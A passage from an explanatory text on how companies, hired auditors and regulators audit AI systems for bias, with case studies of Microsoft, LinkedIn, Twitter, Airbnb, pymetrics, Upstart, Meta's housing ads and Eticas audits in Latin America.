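Raji and colleagues illustrated their internal audit with invented clients. Large companies now run similar procedures, with a form at the start, tests in the middle and a sign-off before launch. They keep most of the results private. LinkedIn, Twitter and Airbnb have published more than most, each about a product that millions of people were already using.

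### From an intake form to a launch

Microsoft has had an internal rulebook for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, since 2019 and recently rebuilt it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for AI applications that it gets from other companies. The first chapter separates models, platforms that customers build on, and finished applications. Some requirements apply to all three, and others apply only in particular scenarios, such as agents that act on a user's behalf.

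A product team at Microsoft starts by answering a few factual questions, and the answers determine the product's risk level and the requirements it must meet. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. Microsoft also carried out more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", which are uses that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Software that ranks job applicants would presumably qualify.

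The 2026 report describes the new rulebook but doesn't reproduce it. The previous version, which Microsoft (2022) published without its internal links, references and examples, shows the work involved more clearly, though some details may have changed. Suppose Microsoft were building the warehouse company's screening software. Before development began, the team would write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose and the people it could affect, and get reviewers to approve it. The team would update the assessment at least once a year and whenever it added a new use.

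For each model, the team would also record how well the inputs and output represent the concepts they stand for, so it would have to justify the proxy it uses for being a good supervisor.

Because the software helps allocate jobs, the team would next choose which groups to compare, including combinations such as older women, and set a maximum acceptable gap in selection rates. It would test the whole system as well as any components it had selected. If the gap was too large, the team would try to reduce it by changing the design, document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, and tell customers about it.

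The team decides how large a gap is acceptable. It could set a minimum impact ratio of 0.9 or 0.6, and the fairness rules don't forbid releasing a product that misses that target. Reviewers may well stop such a product in practice, but customers can't conclude that a product treats groups similarly just because it went through the process.

| Step | What the team or its reviewers examine | Model or system? |
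|---|---|---|
| Intake questions | Basic facts about the product | System |
| Impact assessment | Intended uses, people affected, likely failures | System |
| Fitness for purpose | What each model's inputs and output stand for | Mostly model |
| Fairness tests | Gaps between groups, in components and in the whole product | Both |
| Oversight tests | Whether people can understand and override the output in realistic conditions | System |
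| Release review | Test results and the plan for remaining risks | Both |
| Monitoring | Logs, complaints and repeated tests | System |

The "whole system" in these tests is the part that Microsoft builds, so the tests would miss the effects if the warehouse company later changed its threshold. Under the 2022 rules, when another company controls the interface, Microsoft's team must give that company guidance on human oversight. The new chapter on deployment doesn't fill this gap, because it covers Microsoft's own use of other companies' applications.

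Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a report summary, says the company must now look beyond individual models to how models, tools, data and people interact. This scope resembles that of a system-level audit, but the controls listed are agent identities, tool permissions and monitoring of actions. These controls limit what software can do but don't measure how different groups of people fare.

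Reports from outside the company have a similar slant. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The most common subjects were malicious use, weapons (including chemical and biological ones), and attacks that inject commands into a system. Unlike a security researcher who has found a flaw, a job applicant with an unfairly low score usually doesn't know there is anything to report.

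### What staff can and cannot answer

A template shows what a company asks its staff, but the staff may not know the answers. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysed 107 completed assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight people there. Product teams answered more than two dozen questions about each system, with help from a specially trained colleague. The aim was to find where a deeper examination was needed, so the assessments did not include a full audit of each system's code or outputs.

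The teams knew about some obscure ways their systems could cause harm. One feature compiled an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks, which shut out some newcomers. Recommendations could be worse in countries where the company had little data on listening habits. Checks for account abuse could wrongly flag users from particular groups and make them verify their accounts again. An outsider might need months of testing to discover the track minimum, which the engineers could simply write down.

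The assessments led to projects that improved recommendations and search, and some teams began using less data. But many teams did not know how to test for fairness, or how large a gap should prompt them to act. Others lacked data, or had inherited old software that nobody on the team fully understood. Teams also struggled to find time to address problems they had identified themselves, because other product work took priority.

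Each team assessed its own system, which was the most serious weakness for a system-level audit. Recommendations passed through several systems with different owners, and a team could struggle to get a fix from another team whose output it depended on. Staff did not always see the whole process, so a company could complete all 107 forms and still miss a gap that built up from one step to the next.

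### LinkedIn splits the problem in two

LinkedIn tries to spare its engineers from having to decide what is fair. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), written by company staff, separates equal treatment by the AI from the fairness of the product as a whole. Suppose a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women, and women make up 20% of the people qualified for the job. If the AI's scores are equally accurate for both sexes, the engineers have done their part. Whether to show the recruiter more women is a product decision. For instance, LinkedIn might add a notice that women are underrepresented in the results and suggest a broader search.

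When a product distributes something scarce, LinkedIn defines equal treatment as calibration, which means that men and women with the same score should later have the same average results. The company applied this test to "People Also Viewed", a list of suggested profiles shown beside the one a member is reading. The list is LinkedIn's second-largest source of profile views, so people ranked low on it can miss out on useful contacts.

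Women turned out to make more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them. The gap was 13.3% on LinkedIn's measure. The company's rules told the engineers to look for the cause, and to try remedies that did not use gender before any that did. They found no shortage of women in the data and no input that they considered unjustifiable. They then compared several remedies offline:

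| Remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Add a large set of general information about members | 13.1% |
| Best automated choice of extra information, without gender | 10.7% |
| Add gender as an input | 2.8% |
| Adjust the finished scores separately for men and women | 0% |

LinkedIn tried the last remedy in a live experiment that compared the old rankings with the adjusted ones. The gap shrank, and activity such as clicks on the suggested profiles rose by 2%. But the change also showed women's profiles to more people, which could have exposed them to more harassment, so the team compared how women responded to requests and messages. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests under the new rankings, compared with 20.3% under the old ones. They replied to slightly fewer messages and reported 4.6 requests per 100,000 as unwanted, compared with 4.7. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues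 call these comparisons reasonable but rough, because the same woman could appear in both versions for different viewers.

This is a thorough audit of one property of one ranking. The check for harassment is especially good, because a team that cared only about calibration would have stopped when the gap closed. But calibration takes members' behaviour as given, so if members prefer to connect with men for bad reasons, a well-calibrated model will learn to rank men higher. The paper admits that equal treatment may preserve the status quo and calls this a "conscious choice", because product teams can work on outcomes separately. It gives detailed results for the algorithm but much less evidence about whether the product teams succeed.

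### Twitter drops an algorithm

Twitter automatically cropped photographs to fit different screens, using a model that predicted where people would look. In autumn 2020, users complained that it favoured light-skinned people when a picture showed two faces, and that it sometimes focused on women's bodies instead of their heads. Twitter employees Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) investigated both complaints in *Image Cropping on Twitter* and recommended that the company stop using the algorithm.

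They collected photographs of celebrities, labelled by race and gender, and put two people side by side to see which one the model chose. They compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men in every combination, with 10,000 random pairs for each. The model strongly favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time, which corresponds to an impact ratio of 36.5 ÷ 63.5, or about 0.57.

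Twitter made the bias worse by centring the crop on the single highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.49, everyone would see the first face, even though the scores were almost equal. A hiring threshold has the same effect on applicants who score just above and just below it.

The results also depended on the design of the test. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women weakened. They suspected that light skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds common in the photographs, but could not confirm it. To check the second complaint, they examined 100 pictures of each gender and found that the crop missed the head in no more than three, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

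The test used celebrity photographs rather than users' posts, so it cannot show how often Twitter cropped out real users. Yee and colleagues still recommended that the company drop this kind of cropping. They argued that even if cropping rates were equal across groups, people would have no say in how Twitter presented them, and no fairness metric would reveal this. In May 2021 Twitter's mobile apps began showing photographs of standard proportions in full. The researchers also published their code, so outsiders could repeat the test.

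### Airbnb measures hosts as well as software

LinkedIn and Twitter mainly tested algorithms, but Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, measures how often guests in the United States get the booking they ask for. Software confirms some bookings immediately, and hosts accept or refuse the others, so the results reflect both the software and the hosts' decisions. Airbnb compares guests by perceived race, which it judges from first names and profile photographs. Fortune (2022) reported that the first results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. The newest figures, in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), are for 2023. The last row of the table compares the shares of guests who did not get the booking.

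| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Black failure rate ÷ white failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The gap nearly halved, as Airbnb emphasises, but a guest perceived as Black was still 37% more likely to fail to book than one perceived as white, compared with 46% in 2021. This relative gap shrank much less because failures became rarer for everyone. The problem would barely show in an impact ratio, which was already 0.97 in 2021.

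Some of the changes behind the improvement had little to do with machine learning. Some hosts allowed instant booking only for guests with a good record, which had meant a recommendation from the host after every reviewed stay. Airbnb relaxed that definition. It had found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, which help guests get bookings, so it made it easier for people to receive a review when a companion had made the booking. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered.

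It is hard to tell how much these changes helped. Success rates rose for every group, and Airbnb made 535 updates to its service over three years. The company believes the project supported hundreds of thousands of bookings, but its report includes no experiment comparing guests with and without the changes. The measure also starts when a guest clicks "Reserve", so it leaves out people who gave up after earlier refusals and any bias in which homes appeared in search results.

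Even so, Project Lighthouse is the closest of these cases to a system-level audit, because it measures what happened to people regardless of the cause. The warehouse company would do the equivalent by counting who got the job.

### Chatbots in use

A chatbot has no list of applicants or bookings to compare, so developers have to create comparisons. For a 2024 study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI gave ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name, the same requests under names that suggested different genders or races. A second language model then judged whether the differences between answers reflected harmful stereotypes. The second model found that they did in roughly one in 1,000 answers on average, and in about one in 100 in the worst cases, which involved an older model. Human raters agreed with the second model more than 90% of the time about gender but less often about race,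 so the results for race are less reliable.

That study resembled ordinary use, but developers also publish results from narrower tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic included one called BBQ in their system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. The correct answer to some of them is "unknown" because they don't contain enough information, but a biased model tends to pick the person who fits the stereotype. BBQ is a model-level evaluation, so a good result is little evidence that a chatbot summarises men's and women's job applications equally well.

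Both companies also published tests of political bias in 2025. OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to politically charged, and checked the answers for faults such as covering only one side. In a separate check of real use, it estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same help from opposing political positions, and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of them.

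The two figures are not comparable, though OpenAI's looks far better. OpenAI's rate covers all answers, and most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with politics. If only one answer in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all answers would mean bias in a tenth of the political ones. Both companies also relied mainly on their own language models to grade the answers, and those models could share the biases being tested.

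Microsoft's 2026 report lists "fair representation of people" among the subjects of its internal benchmarks, but its chapters on developing and deploying AI contain no results for different groups. Its account of two image generators describes tests for violence, nudity and risks to children. It doesn't mention whether a request for a picture of a nurse or a manager produces stereotypes, although the 2022 rules required a check for stereotyping in systems that depict people. Microsoft may well have run such a check, but readers can't tell from the report.

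### What insiders can do, and what they leave out

Employees can examine logs of real decisions, ask the engineers why a rule exists, run experiments on live users, and fix the problems they find. Outside auditors can rarely do these things. An outsider might have noticed that LinkedIn's rankings underrated women, but could not have tested a correction on members and checked how often the women then reported unwanted requests.

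The public cases probably give too favourable a picture of internal audits. In each one, the company found a moderate problem and either reduced it or recommended a remedy. A company has much less reason to publish an audit that found a large bias it chose not to fix. Microsoft carried out thousands of reviews in a year and published a handful of case studies. In one of them, staff examined more than 2,000 images from a new image generator and reported that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful, without saying how many.

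Internal auditors also depend on the goodwill of the executives whose products they examine. Twitter laid off nearly all of the team responsible for the cropping audit in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept the office that runs the Responsible AI Standard. A company can keep its written procedures after such cuts, but they are much less useful without people who have the time and authority to carry them out.

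Few outsiders check the results. LinkedIn wrote in 2023 that it would "explore" audits by external experts, but did not commit to them. Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and attacks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It can therefore give outsiders access when it wants to, but its report doesn't describe a comparable outside check on bias.

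Companies give several reasons for keeping audits confidential, including privacy, since tests for bias often need sensitive data. LinkedIn's engineers cannot normally see members' unencrypted demographic data, and a separate system calculates the fairness results for them. Airbnb studies perceived race only in aggregate and does not attach it to individual accounts, according to its *2024 update* (2024). These precautions are sensible, but they are a poor argument against publishing totals, since Airbnb protects individual data and still publishes aggregate figures.

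Companies also want to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming their systems. These are fair reasons to withhold code or exact fraud-detection rules, but seldom to withhold selection rates. Staff may also speak more frankly in private. Ashar and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity and encouraged them to be honest. Engineers who expected their doubts to be made public might well leave the difficult questions blank.

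A document showing that a product disadvantages women could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company that tests carefully may create more evidence against itself than one that doesn't test. Microsoft's 2022 rules told teams to consult a lawyer about how to reduce gaps between groups and how to record the trade-offs. As long as publication is voluntary, a cautious company has good reason to test in private or not at all.

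## What do hired auditors and certifiers examine?

A company can also hire outsiders to examine its system, often because customers or critics don't trust the company's own results. A 2024 UK government study identified 524 firms supplying AI assurance, 84 of them specialists, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). Hired auditors can examine only what their contract allows, so their conclusions depend heavily on terms the parties agreed on before testing.

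### What the contract decides

If the vendor of the warehouse software hired an auditor, they would first agree on the scope, meaning which product to examine, which questions to answer and which standard to apply. Their contract would probably leave out the threshold that the warehouse company sets, because the vendor doesn't control it. The contract would also specify access, such as whether the auditor may read the code, query the model or interview staff.

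After the tests, the auditor would normally send the vendor a draft. The vendor could correct mistakes and remove trade secrets, but it might also press for gentler wording, so it matters who has the final say over the text. It matters just as much who may publish the report, because if only the vendor can, it may release a flattering summary and withhold the rest.

Some clients hire a law firm to audit their systems. *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) describes the work of one such firm, BNH.AI, which uses outside standards such as employment law and bank regulators' guidance on models. The firm can almost never discuss its audits because most are confidential and covered by legal privilege, which protects lawyer-client communications from disclosure. Privilege may make a nervous company more willing to look for bias, but it also means the people affected rarely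 learn what the auditors found.

One client, IQT Labs, did share summaries of two audits. In the first, BNH.AI tested software that detects deepfakes and needed to know the race and gender of the people in the videos. Nobody had recorded this, and in a deepfake the face and the body can come from people of different groups, so each needed its own label. Hall also warns that a hiring system can shut out applicants who can't see the screen or who struggle to type, even if its results are perfectly balanced across demographic groups. An auditor whose contract covers only those results would have no reason to check for this.

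### Seven pymetrics models

The contract and budget for the pymetrics audit are public. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how a team at Northeastern University examined the company's hiring games in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university and paid in full before seeing any findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly. It could review drafts, but the auditors had the final say and could publish negative results. Only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential.

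The lead auditor also promised not to take a job with a competitor, according to Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits*, a page with the project's documents. The auditors did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run. These terms protect well against a client that wants to buy a favourable answer, but less well against a narrow question, because pymetrics helped set the scope.

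The company claimed that its process for building models ensured it released only those that satisfied the four-fifths rule in its own tests. The auditors agreed to examine whether the process did this, and divided the task into five questions.

| Question | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as documented? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
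| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No, and the training data had no obvious substitutes such as postcodes |
| Can a client's biased data get past the tests? | Not in any of the auditors' attempts |
| Can staff release a biased model? | The software would allow it, but staff complete a checklist of over 100 questions and a colleague reviews it |
| Does the way staff clean the data distort the tests? | Not enough to change the result |

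To answer the third question, the auditors imagined a dishonest client that gave pymetrics false data about its best employees, for example by having one person play the games 50 times. The auditors found that such data could make the search for a fair model fail, but could not get an unfair model past pymetrics' fairness checks.

The last question arose because some players skipped games, and pymetrics filled in their missing results with the median. Groups differed in how much data was missing and in how they played, so the median might have been a better estimate for some groups than for others. The auditors tried several other ways of filling in the missing results and tested the model again. It still satisfied the four-fifths rule at every threshold up to the 80th percentile.

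This test covered one model. Pymetrics had given the auditors eight notebooks, the files in which its data scientists build models. One was blank and seven came from completed projects, but only one of the seven came with its data. Pymetrics had chosen five of the other six at random, and the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The company had more than 600 active client projects in the first ten months of 2020. Reading seven notebooks is a reasonable way to check a standard procedure, but it provides little evidence about the models pymetrics customised.

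Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, which had many exclusions. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, and they left out the company's yearly tests on real applicants.

This last exclusion turned out to be important. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each group. The auditors warned that these players might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, but considered the yearly tests a reasonable safeguard. The 2026 study of pymetrics applicants later found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions it tested. Both findings can be correct, because the applicants may have differed from the past players.

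### The argument over HireVue

The hiring-software vendor HireVue announced in January 2021 that ORCAA's audit had found its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the audit report, objected in *Fast Company* that it didn't support such a broad conclusion. He pointed out that ORCAA had examined only one use, HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The audit did not cover the products that drew the most criticism, which analysed faces or predicted employees' performance.

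ORCAA's work may have been sound within those limits. But a customer who read only the announcement could easily have thought that the audit covered every HireVue product, and HireVue's terms for releasing the report made this harder to check. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that algorithms can make hiring fairer, but that nobody can count on this without meaningful standards. Without such standards, each client can choose an audit question on which its product is likely to do well.

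### Certificates and levels of assurance

Some companies seek a certificate for how they manage AI. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

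For the warehouse company, a certifier might ask whether someone reviews the impact ratio every month and whether the minutes record what happened next. The company could still get the certificate with a ratio of 0.6 if it had followed its own procedure for such a result. An auditor of outcomes would calculate the ratio and compare it with a limit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the standard a low bar because it certifies an organisation's processes and documentation and does not assess how a deployed system behaves. That seems right as a warning to customers, but good procedures do have some value, since a company that reviews its ratios every month is more likely to notice a problem than one that never calculates them.

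A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for how certifiers run these audits and what their staff must know about AI. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against those rules. This should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable, but it doesn't extend what the certificates cover.

Some AI auditors have borrowed accountants' terms for how sure an auditor is. With "reasonable assurance", auditors collect enough evidence to state that a claim is correct in all important respects. With "limited assurance", they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong.

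The warehouse company might claim that it recorded every change to its threshold last year. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the manager, read the procedure and look at a few entries. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably compare the full record with the software's own logs and test whether anyone could change the threshold without leaving a trace. Neither level guarantees that the claim is true, and both cover only what the company claimed. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the company recorded every change without knowing whether the changes harmed anyone.

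### Singapore tests applications

In early 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 firms that test it. The firms tested whole applications, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents, instead of the language models underneath.

The organisers reported in May 2025 that the participants first had to work out which risks mattered for each application. Ready-made test data seldom fitted, so they had to create realistic and difficult cases. They also found that checking only the final output might not be enough. For instance, a chatbot that looks up a company's policy before answering may find the wrong document or misread the right one, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. Many testers used language models to grade the results, which the organisers thought required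 skill and caution.

The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test applications in use, but much weaker evidence of how well such applications usually perform, because the participants volunteered. Testing an application is also not a system-level audit unless the testers follow what people do with the output.

### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

The vendors pymetrics and HireVue hired their auditors themselves, but the lending platform Upstart agreed with two of its critics on who would monitor its model. The model decides whether to approve loans and at what price, using information that includes the applicant's education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it agreed with the group and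 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the model and publish reports.

Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where one racial minority made up at least 80% of students had the same average as the rest. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no sign that any single input closely substituted for race, sex or age, but the method could not rule out that several inputs did so in combination.

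The monitor did find a gap in approvals, with an impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.90, the limit it used in place of the usual 0.8. Under US lending law, such a gap isn't necessarily illegal if the model serves a legitimate business need, but the lender may still have to switch if another model would meet that need with less discriminatory results. The monitor therefore trained many alternatives to the core of Upstart's model. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), concentrates on two of them.

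| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Somewhat higher | Raised to at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model predicts every borrower's behaviour correctly, which the monitor knew was false. Model 2 did as well as the existing model on the narrower task of predicting who would default.

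Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much extra error is acceptable. Upstart measures error by dividing its past loans into parts, training the model on all but one and testing it on the part left out, then repeating this until it has tested every part. The results vary from part to part. The monitor calculated that the average from a new set of five test parts would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the average Upstart reported. It reasoned that if Upstart was willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, it had little reason to reject an alternative within the same 10 points. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

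Upstart measures the difference between the two models on each part of the data. Its method and the monitor's can give opposite answers. For example, two delivery drivers might take the same route every day, with traffic making both of their times vary by ten minutes. If the second driver always takes four minutes longer than the first, Upstart's method would show that he is slower. The monitor would ask whether four minutes matters to a firm that tolerates ten-minute delays from traffic.

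Upstart's method seems better for finding out which model is more accurate, because variation that affects both models cancels out. But the legal question is whether the fairer model would meet the business need, and a consistent difference in accuracy can be too small to matter. The monitor tried to show this with loans from a later period. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the years used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The result is suggestive at best, because the monitor had chosen which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans.

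One weakness of the monitor's rule is that the margin depends partly on how much testing the company does. With 15 test parts instead of five, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would still qualify, but barely. It seems odd that a lender could reduce its duty to adopt a fairer model by measuring the current one more often.

Upstart changed its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future versions instead of Model 2. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 limit for starting a search, but rejected the rule on acceptable error, and the two sides never resolved that disagreement. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter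 approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

This is one of the most informative commissioned audits because readers can see where the auditor and the company disagreed and judge the arguments for themselves. The monitor analysed only the lending model, not marketing or loan servicing, and cautioned that a lender's approval rates may look fair because its marketing has already screened out disadvantaged people.

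The monitor's final report found pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to exceed the monitor's limit. Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) stated instead that the monitor had found no pricing disparities.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Sometimes a government sets the terms of an audit. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of discrimination in housing advertising, partly because of the algorithms that choose which Facebook users see an advertisement. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled within days. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

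The system compares two audiences for each housing advertisement and is designed to reduce the differences between them. The eligible audience is the users who could have seen the advertisement under the advertiser's settings, with more weight for those who had recently seen more housing advertisements. The actual audience is the users who did see it. The variance is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to make the audiences match. For example, if women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 43% of the actual audience, the variance for sex is 7%.

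The settlement required Meta to keep enough advertisements within two variance limits, 10% and 5%, but not to close every gap. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the consulting firm that checked the figures, gives the targets and results. The table covers advertisements with at least 300 views.

| | Target for April 2023 | Result | Target from December 2023 |
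|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta met every target, but even the final targets allowed a racial gap of more than 10% in about a fifth of advertisements. The variance also measures the size of a gap but not its direction, so the public figures don't show whether Black users, for instance, usually saw fewer of these advertisements than they should have.

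Users don't tell Meta their race, so the company estimates it from their surnames and postcodes using census data. If someone's estimated probability of belonging to a group is at least 50%, Meta counts them as a member. Otherwise it leaves them out of the figures for race. Meta also adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

Guidehouse tested these choices on about 10,000 invented people. The noise usually made the gaps look larger, so it probably didn't make Meta's results look better than they were. With a probability cut-off of 50% and no noise, 54.2% of the invented advertisements had a variance of 5% or less, but with a cut-off of 60%, only 12.9% did. Guidehouse accepted 50% because it is consistent with research and industry practice. The invented data can't show that Meta would have missed its targets with a different cut-off, but anyone comparing such results across companies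 would need to know which cut-off each one used.

For the real advertisements, Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same percentages. It confirmed that Meta's arithmetic was correct and that the method worked on test data, but it had no data on individual views and relied on Meta for the totals. Guidehouse describes itself as an independent third party, although Meta proposed it for the role and the Justice Department consented.

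The audit covered only the delivery of advertisements, not whether anyone got a home. Unlike most commissioned audits, it had numerical targets, a court order and public reports every few months. Meta also planned to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*. That would affect the first step of the warehouse company's hiring, but Guidehouse's figures cover only housing.

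Meta's obligation to meet the targets ended with the agreement on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from late 2024. At one report every four months, there would have been about five more before the agreement ended. There seems to be no public account of whether Meta has kept the system running since then or whether the gaps have grown.

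### One audit published and one withheld

Eticas, which sells audits and carried out the one at Barcelona Activa, has examined systems for governments and development banks in Latin America. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who wrote their paper for the Eticas Foundation, describe three full audits in the region, one of which the clients published.

Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient's condition is likely to get worse. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit, which makes it a second-party audit, although the paper's summary table calls it third-party. Eticas interviewed developers and hospital staff, reviewed how the system handled personal data, and analysed 2,874 records from one hospital.

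The system predicts deaths in hospital and is designed to raise too many alarms so that it misses fewer patients. It predicted death for 31.2% of the men and 26.2% of the women, while 17.4% of the men and 12.3% of the women died. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alarms were correct for 67.9% of the men flagged but only 39.3% of the women, and it was also more likely to miss women in danger. The exact figures for this age group are uncertain because few patients that young would have died in a dataset of this size. Eticas recommended that the developer recalibrate the system and that hospitals warn their staff, which takes little effort and is worthwhile even with this uncertainty.

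The second audit examined a model that scored 3.9 million children for a national child-welfare agency, using 280 variables from sources such as school and criminal records. Each month the model produced lists for local offices in pilot areas, suggesting alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores. The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, but officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers had tried five targets and chose programme entry because the model could predict it best.

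This proxy target misses many abused children, who never enter such a programme because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore directed caseworkers to children who resembled the agency's past cases, and tended to leave out those the agency had always missed.

The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks people, where 1 is perfect. At the threshold in use, the model flagged 73% of the children who were later separated from their families. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated. If the agency flagged 50 of every 1,000 children, it would identify about two of those three, and the other 48 or so alerts would be false alarms. A caseworker who hears only the 0.94 score could easily trust the alerts too much.

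The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still received higher scores on average. The omission only made the difference harder to monitor. Scores also rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and Eticas concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although the developers had excluded that age group from training and testing.

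An international institution that had funded the model prompted this audit, and Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The clients never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the findings six years later without naming the country or the institution, as their confidentiality agreement requires, so nobody else can check the findings. The two want funders to require publication in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress. Eticas doesn't know whether the agency adopted any of its recommendations, and assumes the model is still scoring children.

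## How do outsiders audit a system without its owner's help?

Eticas had inside access to the child-welfare model, but its clients decided whether to release the report. Academics, journalists and campaign groups who work without a contract can publish what they find, but they usually have no code, logs or records of decisions. So they have to use the system as a customer would, collect what its users see, or work from what its owner has published.

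### Changing one thing at a time

The paired tests that researchers first used on landlords and employers would also work on the warehouse company. The auditor submits 500 pairs of equivalent applications through the ordinary online form, with a man's name and a woman's name assigned at random within each pair, and counts the phone calls. If 100 of the "men" and 70 of the "women" get calls, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the names probably caused it.

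The test doesn't show which step caused the gap, and it also misses rules that harm women indirectly. If the model lowers scores for career breaks, which more women than men have, two applications with identical careers will still get identical scores, and the company will pass.

### Who sees a job advertisement

An auditor can't easily send fictitious people to an advertising platform, because the platform chooses among its real users. Researchers have got around this by becoming advertisers. An advertiser decides who is eligible to see an advertisement (targeting), and the platform decides which of those people see it (delivery). In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to test whether delivery could be uneven when the targeting was neutral.

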